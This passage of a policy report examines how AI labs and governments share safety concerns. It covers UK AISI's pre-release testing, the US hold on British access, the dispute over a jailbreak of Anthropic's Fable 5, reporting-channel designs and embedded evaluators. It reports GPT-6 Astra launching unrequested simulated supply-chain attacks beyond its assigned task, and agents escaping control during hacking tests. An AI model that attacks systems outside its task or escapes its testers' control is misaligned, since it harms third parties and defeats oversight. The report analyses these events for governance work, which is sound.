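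Retests are easy to skip. After a launch, the lab's engineers move on to the next model, and a testing body with a small budget has new models to test. The agreement may also cover only the period before release. If nobody retests the model, the public record ends with the lab's unverified statement that it has fixed the flaw.

### Publishing the result

A public report lets people outside the agreement, such as the electricity companies that use the substation controller, act on a finding. It usually has to wait until the flaw is repaired and leave out the method for exploiting it. OpenAI and Anthropic both waited, and described mostly flaws they had fixed or were using to improve their safeguards. That was responsible, but it means readers can't tell from their accounts how many flaws remained.

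A number reported without its test conditions can mislead readers. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy avoids this by stating that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and some standard Windows protections were disabled. It also discloses that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems more easily than UK AISI had intended. Without these details, an executive might conclude that an AI model can break into any company for $168.

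The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, had reviewed the security design of the simulated network. It published its own advice alongside the results, including to repair weaknesses within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. It also warned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC could publish advice based on another agency's test without delay partly because it already knew how the test worked. In the United States, CAISI has halted public reports, so its tests can't lead to public advice in this way, at least for now.

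A joint evaluation should keep a list of everyone who received the results, because published results sometimes need correcting. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's figures on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test, and recorded the change in the system card's log. Agencies that had copied the old figures would have needed to know about the change.

### Washington asks labs to hold models back from Britain

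Before September 2026, UK AISI regularly tested leading American models before their release. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that only some US organisations had access, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

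On 24 September Politico reported a wider policy. ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

A senior US official explained to Politico that the government wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners got access. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request also fits the June executive order, under which labs may show a model to the US government before other trusted partners.

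There is a serious argument for this. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it a head start, and each additional organisation with an unprotected copy is another place where the model could be stolen or misused. UK AISI's accident in July showed that a capable tester can lose control of its agents, although the US official quoted didn't mention it. But the labs may be a bigger weakness than their British testers. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said the companies' security wouldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

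The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can tackle them alone. It added that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and with both labs. The reply gives a good reason for Britain to test the models, since British hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, but it doesn't address the American argument about who should go first.

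The hold didn't last long. On 12 October Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph had reported that he lobbied for the change, and that it covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

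### What a British test added

According to Mint, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September, the institute published its finding that, in simulations, Astra completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks, and they involved no real systems.

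The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest equal number of runs that could produce both percentages is 48 for each model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with that few runs, Wilson's formula gives 95% intervals of about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, which don't overlap. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, and the result would be less convincing if most of the attacks came from one unusual scenario. UK AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so the figures don't show how often the public version would attack.

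OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions the user didn't want. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells protection against such attacks, describes a simulation that recorded 34 serious warnings for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol.

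Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse when attacking someone else's software would make a difficult hacking task easier. An agency choosing a model for office work could reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's tests, while one that plans to use it for security testing should worry about UK AISI's. If UK AISI hadn't tested the model, the second agency might have seen mostly reassuring numbers.

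### What the hold is known to have changed

It is tempting to conclude from this example that the American hold left similar dangers undiscovered, but the evidence supports a much narrower claim.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release | Documented | Its director acknowledged the lack of access to a parliamentary committee |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | Documented | The same letter, and UK AISI's published finding |
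| ONCD asked labs to wait for a US review | Well supported | An unnamed US official; confirmation by a British official |
| The request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Inferred | Timing, and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government |
| UK AISI missed the models that both labs launched on 22 September | Inferred | Press reports based on the request; no confirmation from either lab |
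| A serious flaw went unfound because of the hold | No public evidence | |

Mythos 5.1 came out before the press knew of ONCD's request, and the published accounts don't give the request's date. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The link is therefore likely but unproven. The models launched on 22 September were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that UK AISI wouldn't get to test new models from the two labs, but neither company had replied to his questions. Narayan's promise about the latest generation of models doesn't establish whether UK AISI received Mythos 5.1. The evidence about OpenAI is better, because by December UK AISI had been able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

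A US review that always goes first could also make British tests less useful without blocking any of them. Suppose a lab finishes a model 45 days before its launch. If the US review takes the 30 days that the June order allows, UK AISI gets 15 days, enough for about two rounds of attack and repair at the weekly pace of its work with OpenAI in 2025. If the lab finishes the model 30 days before the launch, UK AISI gets no time unless the lab postpones. Outsiders would still read that UK AISI had access, and might not notice that its reports had become shorter or arrived after the launch.

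The US government says this delay gives it time to secure American computer systems. That is a reason for it to go first in testing a model's hacking ability, but a much weaker reason to delay British tests of safeguards against biological misuse, where there is no American software to patch. The two governments could start the safeguard tests on the same day, provided the lab can give UK AISI a version of the model that keeps its protections against hacking. For the hacking tests, they could agree on a time limit for the US review, so that the lab knows when it may send the model to UK AISI.

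## Resolving a dispute over a concern

A government and a lab can disagree about how serious a flaw is. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone until 1 July. Hersman, who wants a permanent centre for sharing such information, called the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went.

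### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong filters against hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and planned to catch them through monitoring, so it kept customers' data for 30 days.

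*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that some officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

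Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass within days of the launch and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to two people familiar with Amazon. He added that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. Amazon won't discuss the conversation.

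Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nobody has published what the companies said. If they had all heard about Amazon's finding, officials had one piece of evidence rather than six.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

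Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The letter thus applied the deemed-export rule to a commercial product. The order didn't bar Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company disabled both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

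Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised that the letter effectively meant a shutdown. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, the government wanted a shutdown that the letter did not explicitly require.

### Talks and settlement

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. The Commerce Department planned to meet three of them on Monday 15 June, and officials had also scheduled meetings with the CIA and the president's science adviser, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. They cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many specialists say no lab knows how to build such safeguards, so the engineers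 may have been trying to meet a demand they couldn't satisfy.

CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's early changes inadequate, according to the US official, and the company made more. The eventual fix was a new filter meant only to block the reported technique.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained under the order. The next day, other agencies had approved it, but it still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls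 on both models on 30 June.

According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution" but maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These statements explain why the models could return, but they do not establish whether the bypass had been dangerous.

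### Where the accounts conflict

Most accounts of the calls come from unnamed people on one side or the other. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the main public version of the government's case. He said Amodei had refused to act and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a Politico report in which senior White House officials said the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

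| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the launch? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order | The government explicitly approved the launch | Neither side has published a record |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, after hours of requests | No; it had 90 minutes and no details | Disputed, mostly by unnamed sources |
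| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It was narrow, and other public models could do the same | Anthropic described its comparison; officials described no results |
| Why did the government act? | Amazon's warning, and perhaps suspected Chinese access | A misunderstanding | The link with China is unverified |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | CAISI and the NSA rejected early repairs | CAISI found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Both versions of CAISI's view are second-hand |

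Each side's account of the launch has a weakness. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected, but that isn't explicit approval. The charge about the executive order is weak because agencies still had more than seven weeks to create the order's voluntary framework when Fable 5 came out.

The two reports about CAISI may both be true. Its testers could have considered the safeguards very strong overall and still wanted a better fix for one technique. Outsiders can't confirm this without a published assessment.

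The government's motive is harder to establish. One person familiar with the matter said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a hole in Fable 5's filters gives nothing new to people who already have Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. But Lutnick may have listed both simply because they share an underlying model. The motive affects which fix is needed, because a better filter on Fable 5 would not remove a foreign group's existing access to Mythos.

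### Whether a narrow bypass can justify urgent action

A narrow bypass can still do a lot of harm. If a bypass worked only for code that attacks substation controllers, electricity companies would want the lab to stop it at once. Anthropic accepts this in the severity scale it drafted after the dispute, under which reviewers may raise a rating because of a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the bypass is narrow or unreliable. In its statement on 12 June, the company objected to recalling a model because of a narrow bypass when hundreds of millions of people use it. That objection is therefore too sweeping as a general rule.

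Anthropic has a better argument about this particular bypass. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 found some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, at least eight, produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other security specialists wrote to the administration that leading models from other labs had the same issue. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report, so this evidence isn't neutral. The US official says the government ran its own tests, but gave no results that contradict this evidence.

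However, the comparison doesn't address what officials seem to have feared most, which is that the bypass might give access to hacking abilities that only Mythos has. One official told Axios that they didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos, so bypassing its safeguards could expose those abilities. Other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were a sample and don't show what the technique would have produced on harder software.

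Anthropic says the bypass would have produced little. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Anthropic says the bypass let through some of these requests but nothing more dangerous. Someone could check this by trying the technique on harder tasks. Without that test, officials had grounds to demand a quick investigation and some temporary limits, but the public evidence doesn't justify shutting down both models.

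### Whether a lab can repair what it hasn't fully seen

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. But Amazon had told it about the bypass, and by Friday evening it had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had prompted the order, so it could have started on a filter without conceding that the flaw was serious. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first wouldn't do anything. The source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. If the first account is accurate, Anthropic missed its best chance to avoid the order.

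Anthropic had to guess whether Amazon's report was the government's only reason for concern. It could have repaired that bypass and never learned that officials were worried about one of the calls from other companies, or about China. It also couldn't tell when the repair would be good enough, and CAISI and the NSA rejected its early changes. OpenAI had an easier task with ChatGPT Agent, since CAISI gave it a working demonstration and it didn't need several agencies to approve its repair.

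The order may have slowed the repair. Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been the best people to test a new filter, couldn't use either model without approval. UK AISI, which had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, would also have needed US approval to help.

### A procedure for disputed concerns

Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

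Both sides should first work from one evidence file, starting with the original report and its restricted annex. The government would state what it feared, using a tear line if the details were classified. Either side could add evidence but not remove the other's. For example, Anthropic could have searched its customer records for other people using the technique. Fable 5 had been public for only three days on 12 June, and the company kept data for 30 days, so the records should have covered the whole period. The file would also record where each of the six companies' warnings came from.

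Next, a neutral body would repeat the test. CAISI is an awkward choice when its own department has issued the order, and so is the NSA if it has already pressed for controls. An Energy Department laboratory might do it, or a private evaluator that both sides had accepted before any dispute. The testers would choose hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other public models can't, then try them on Fable 5 with and without the bypass.

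| Result for Fable 5 with the bypass | What it would mean | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No better than other public models | The bypass gives attackers little they lack | Repair it through ordinary channels |
| Better on one or two kinds of task | The bypass is narrow but useful to attackers | Block those tasks until a repair passes a retest |
| Close to Mythos 5 | The safeguards have largely failed | Suspend public access |

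Suppose the bypass failed in all 100 attempts at such tasks. By the Wilson formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.7%. That might be acceptable for an attack that takes days to set up, but not for one that an attacker can repeat thousands of times an hour. To avoid repeating their argument over the new results, the two sides should agree beforehand on how many attempts to make and what success rate would count as a failure of the safeguards.

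The government may need to set interim limits during the retest, and these should be proportionate to the risk. The June order was a poor fit for the reported bypass because, if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American could have kept using the bypass while harmless users abroad lost the model.

The earlier example of a lab deciding whether to withdraw a model can help here. Withdrawal lost 100 units if the alarm was false and gained 200 if it was real. Now add a partial limit, such as sending all requests about software flaws to an older model. Suppose it loses 5 if the alarm is false and gains 150 if it is real. If p is the probability of a real danger, withdrawal is better than the partial limit only when its extra benefit exceeds its extra loss:

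50p > 95(1 − p), or p > 66%

The partial limit is better than doing nothing once the chance that the danger is real reaches about 3%, and it remains the best choice up to 66%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the limit works. If the partial limit gained only 50 when the danger was real, withdrawal would be better from about 39%. Officials should therefore ask the lab what it can restrict within an hour, and test whether the restriction stops the bypass, before demanding that it withdraw the model.

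The procedure also needs a deadline and a rule for when the two sides miss it. A lab can benefit from stalling if all limits lapse automatically, while an agency can keep a product off the market by never finishing its review if they all continue. One compromise is that partial limits continue but a full suspension expires after seven days unless the agency shows a reviewer new evidence or proves that the lab is holding up the test. Under that rule, the June order would have come up for review on 19 June, a week before the first partial release.

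Finally, someone should write down the decision, the reasons for it and what would change it. Even a version with the secrets removed would help other labs. OpenAI was negotiating the release of GPT-5.6 during the same weeks, but couldn't see what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, according to Axios. By July, the government had to approve which organisations got early access to some models from both labs, according to people CNBC spoke to. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House called participation voluntary. A written decision would show a lab whether it was required to comply or only asked to.

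A lab also needs a way to appeal to a body outside the department that issued the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. But a lawsuit can be too slow to help. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, almost six months passed between the formal designation in March and the California ruling that set it aside. A small standing panel with security clearances could examine the evidence and rule within days, and the lab could still go to court afterwards.

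### When there is no time

An emergency may not leave time for these steps. If criminals were already using a bypass to attack power stations, officials would be wrong to wait for a retest, and a lab would have little justification for demanding one first. Officials may also need to act just as quickly on secret intelligence, without being able to tell the lab why.

In those cases the government should act first and start the procedure immediately afterwards. It could suspend the model for 72 hours, open the evidence file on the first day and have a security-cleared reviewer examine any secret evidence. An official could still act within minutes, but having to defend the decision three days later would give them a reason to record the evidence properly.

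In the June case, there was probably time for more than that. Officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the letter. By the time Anthropic published its statement that Friday, it had found that other public models could discover the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen. A neutral tester with the same material could probably have made that basic comparison before 5:21 pm, but not completed the harder test of whether the bypass reached Mythos-level abilities.

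Acting first isn't always safer, either. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they had to wait at least two weeks to get it back. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Officials considering an emergency shutdown should account for both the attacks that the model might help someone carry out and those that defenders might fail to prevent without it.

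## Choosing a permanent channel

In the 2026 cases, concerns often reached the government by whatever route somebody thought of first. Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak during a call about something else, and OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. A permanent channel would settle in advance who sends a concern, who reads it, what the sender risks and what response the sender gets. Such channels for AI are new or have only been proposed, but civil aviation has run one for about 50 years.

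### What pilots report, and why

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA. NASA employs aviation experts but can't punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

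A pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report with their name on a detachable strip. At least two analysts screen the report, usually within three working days, and may phone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

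The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still investigate and record a violation. It waives the fine or suspension only if all of these are true:

- the person sent the report within 10 days
- the violation was unintentional
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unfit for the job
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years

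NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA may not use any other report to punish the sender.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than 2 million in all. With so many, analysts can notice when a dozen crews have misread the same chart, but they can't work out how common the mistake is because reporting is voluntary.

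Some features of aviation's reporting system would work badly for a few competing labs. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because hundreds of thousands of others could have sent it. But if a report describes an unreleased model that escaped from a hacking test in July, only a few labs could have sent it. The labs also couldn't supply 100,000 reports a year, so analysts would have to investigate single cases instead of waiting for patterns.

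The immunity would also be worth less, because no federal agency licenses frontier models and there are few penalties to waive. Labs have more to fear from lawsuits, lost customers and orders like the one against Fable 5. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A federal agency's promise not to punish a lab wouldn't bind a state attorney general unless Congress wrote it into law.

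NASA's system is a better model for the many companies that use AI. If thousands of hospitals, software firms and electricity suppliers reported their agents' mistakes, it would be easy to hide who sent each report, and patterns would appear. A second kind of aviation programme fits the labs better because it doesn't depend on hiding which company a report came from. Many airlines have a committee that reviews each employee's report and has to agree on a response. It has one member from the airline, one from the FAA and usually one from the employees' union.

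### Five designs for AI

| Design | Who sends | Who reads | What protects the sender | What comes back | Who audits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry clearing house | Member labs | Other member labs | A contract that limits use | Rivals' jailbreaks, threats and test data | No outside body |
| Information sharing and analysis centre for AI | Labs and companies that use their models | Other members; partner agencies | The 2015 Act, for cyber threats | Warnings without the sender's name | Its members or its sponsor |
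| Stronger CAISI | Labs, testers, whistleblowers | CAISI and its partner agencies | Trade-secret law; perhaps a new safe harbour | Test results and comparisons | Congress, GAO, Commerce's inspector general |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Labs and intelligence agencies | Cleared staff from both | A proposed firewall and safe harbour | Tear lines, briefings, advice on filters | Proposed legal oversight and a joint board |
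| Evaluators inside labs | The evaluators | The lab; the public, after redactions | A contract with the lab | Findings and a public report | No outside body yet |

The Frontier Model Forum already runs the clearing house under its members' 2025 agreement. Its main advantage is that its readers are engineers who can test a rival's jailbreak on their own model the same day. The Forum argues that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties or competitive harm, which is a fair reason to keep the reports private. However, the labs also decide which subjects to cover and whom to admit, so they could keep secret a weakness that embarrassed them all. The Forum could reduce that risk by letting an outside auditor read a sample of the reports and publish how many led to a fix. The Forum plans to admit other frontier AI companies, and it would also make sense to admit suppliers such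 as Irregular.

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects reports of threats from companies in one industry and sends warnings to all of them. CSET notes that a bipartisan Senate group suggested one for AI in 2024, and the White House's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, with the Department of Homeland Security in the lead. Electricity companies already have an ISAC. The organisation that runs it also enforces reliability standards for the grid, so it keeps the centre's staff and data away from its enforcement staff. A regulator can therefore sometimes run a confidential channel, if its members trust the separation.

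In the substation case, an AI centre could send the lab's warning to the electricity centre, which knows the right people at each company. If the AI centre instead asked electricity companies to join a second centre and watch a second stream of alerts, it would create another silo.

### A stronger CAISI or a classified centre

CAISI could take in the widest range of concerns, including those about reliability. CSET wants a government body to receive sensitive reports about incidents and models' capabilities, then pass each one to an agency that can act on it. For example, that body could send Homeland Security an evaluator's report that a model has become better at hacking. CSET names CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, as candidates.

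The Bureau would be a poor choice for the same reason the FAA was. CAISI has a milder form of the problem, because it belongs to the department whose Secretary signed the June order against Anthropic. Federal employees can go to prison for leaking a company's trade secrets, but that law doesn't prohibit otherwise lawful sharing between offices in the same department. Congress could bar CAISI from passing voluntary reports to enforcement staff except in a defined emergency. It would also need to give the centre a much larger budget, or reports would wait behind model tests.

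Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would handle what CAISI can't discuss in unclassified meetings. Labs would send suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and outputs, and signs of foreign interest in their models, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Intelligence agencies would add what they know about the people involved, and cleared analysts would combine the two. In the substation case, the analysts could compare the lab's bypass with the intercepted messages of the group whose code won't run on that controller. The lab would get back a tear line, and perhaps advice on designing a filter.

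Hersman models the centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines terrorism intelligence from many agencies. She would bar it from collecting foreign intelligence and from law enforcement, and would forbid anyone to use a lab's reports to punish the lab. Without exceptions to that ban, officials could learn that a model is about to help someone kill people and have no lawful way to restrict the model. But labs will report very little if officials can make exceptions whenever they like. Aviation lists the exceptions beforehand. For AI, the list could be limited to crimes and imminent danger to life, and a regulator would have to build any other case from evidence it got elsewhere.

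Labs would share in governing the centre, so that information flows both ways. This would give them a reason to take part, but it could also let them steer analysts away from awkward subjects. To limit that risk, labs could vote on procedures but not on findings. The public would see almost none of the centre's work, so Congress's intelligence committees would have to read what the centre couldn't publish.

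A new office would add to the many that already exist. Hersman proposes filling gaps instead of centralising, starting with biological threats. That is a sensible place to start, because she finds no established mechanism for government and industry to share information about biological risks, while hacking is already covered by CISA, the ISACs and the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws. But a lab with an unusual concern would have one more office to consider contacting. The government could solve that problem without creating a new office by requiring whichever office first receives a report to forward it to the right one within a day, under the same reference number.

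### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access can read logs and question staff, so she can find problems that nobody has reported.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company wants evaluators to examine that material and report their conclusions. Six employees of the private evaluator METR now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the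 models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish anything about the models OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

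Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee outside Apollo's approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

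Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but an employee who has only a suspicion, and has to let the company know before discussing it, may keep quiet.

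METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what a well-informed outsider can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders without access to private data would have had little basis for that second judgement.

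Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't rule out showing them to CAISI in confidence.

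Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms don't mention any government recipient. A dispute between an evaluator and a lab over a bypass, like the one over Fable 5, may therefore stay inside the company. Each contract should let the evaluator send unredacted findings to a named agency.

A lab that chooses its evaluators can choose ones who depend on it. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace, but non-profits still need funding. Labs could pay into a common fund that an independent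 board distributes.

The dispute over publication shows how much evaluators' terms depend on bargaining. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports. Ten days later, METR got access at Anthropic on much better terms.

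Evaluators also need enough time. The three researchers who examined OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

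Labs can end or narrow these arrangements because no law requires them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways to get labs to protect their models. They rated voluntary collaboration low for both security and compliance, and government-enforced standards high for both but the most burdensome for industry. They studied security practices rather than the sharing of concerns, but a voluntary channel for concerns has the same weakness, because the labs with the most to hide report the least.

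### When the official route fails

Sometimes the person who should act on a concern blocks it instead. An employee can then report it to an outside authority, which is usually called whistleblowing.

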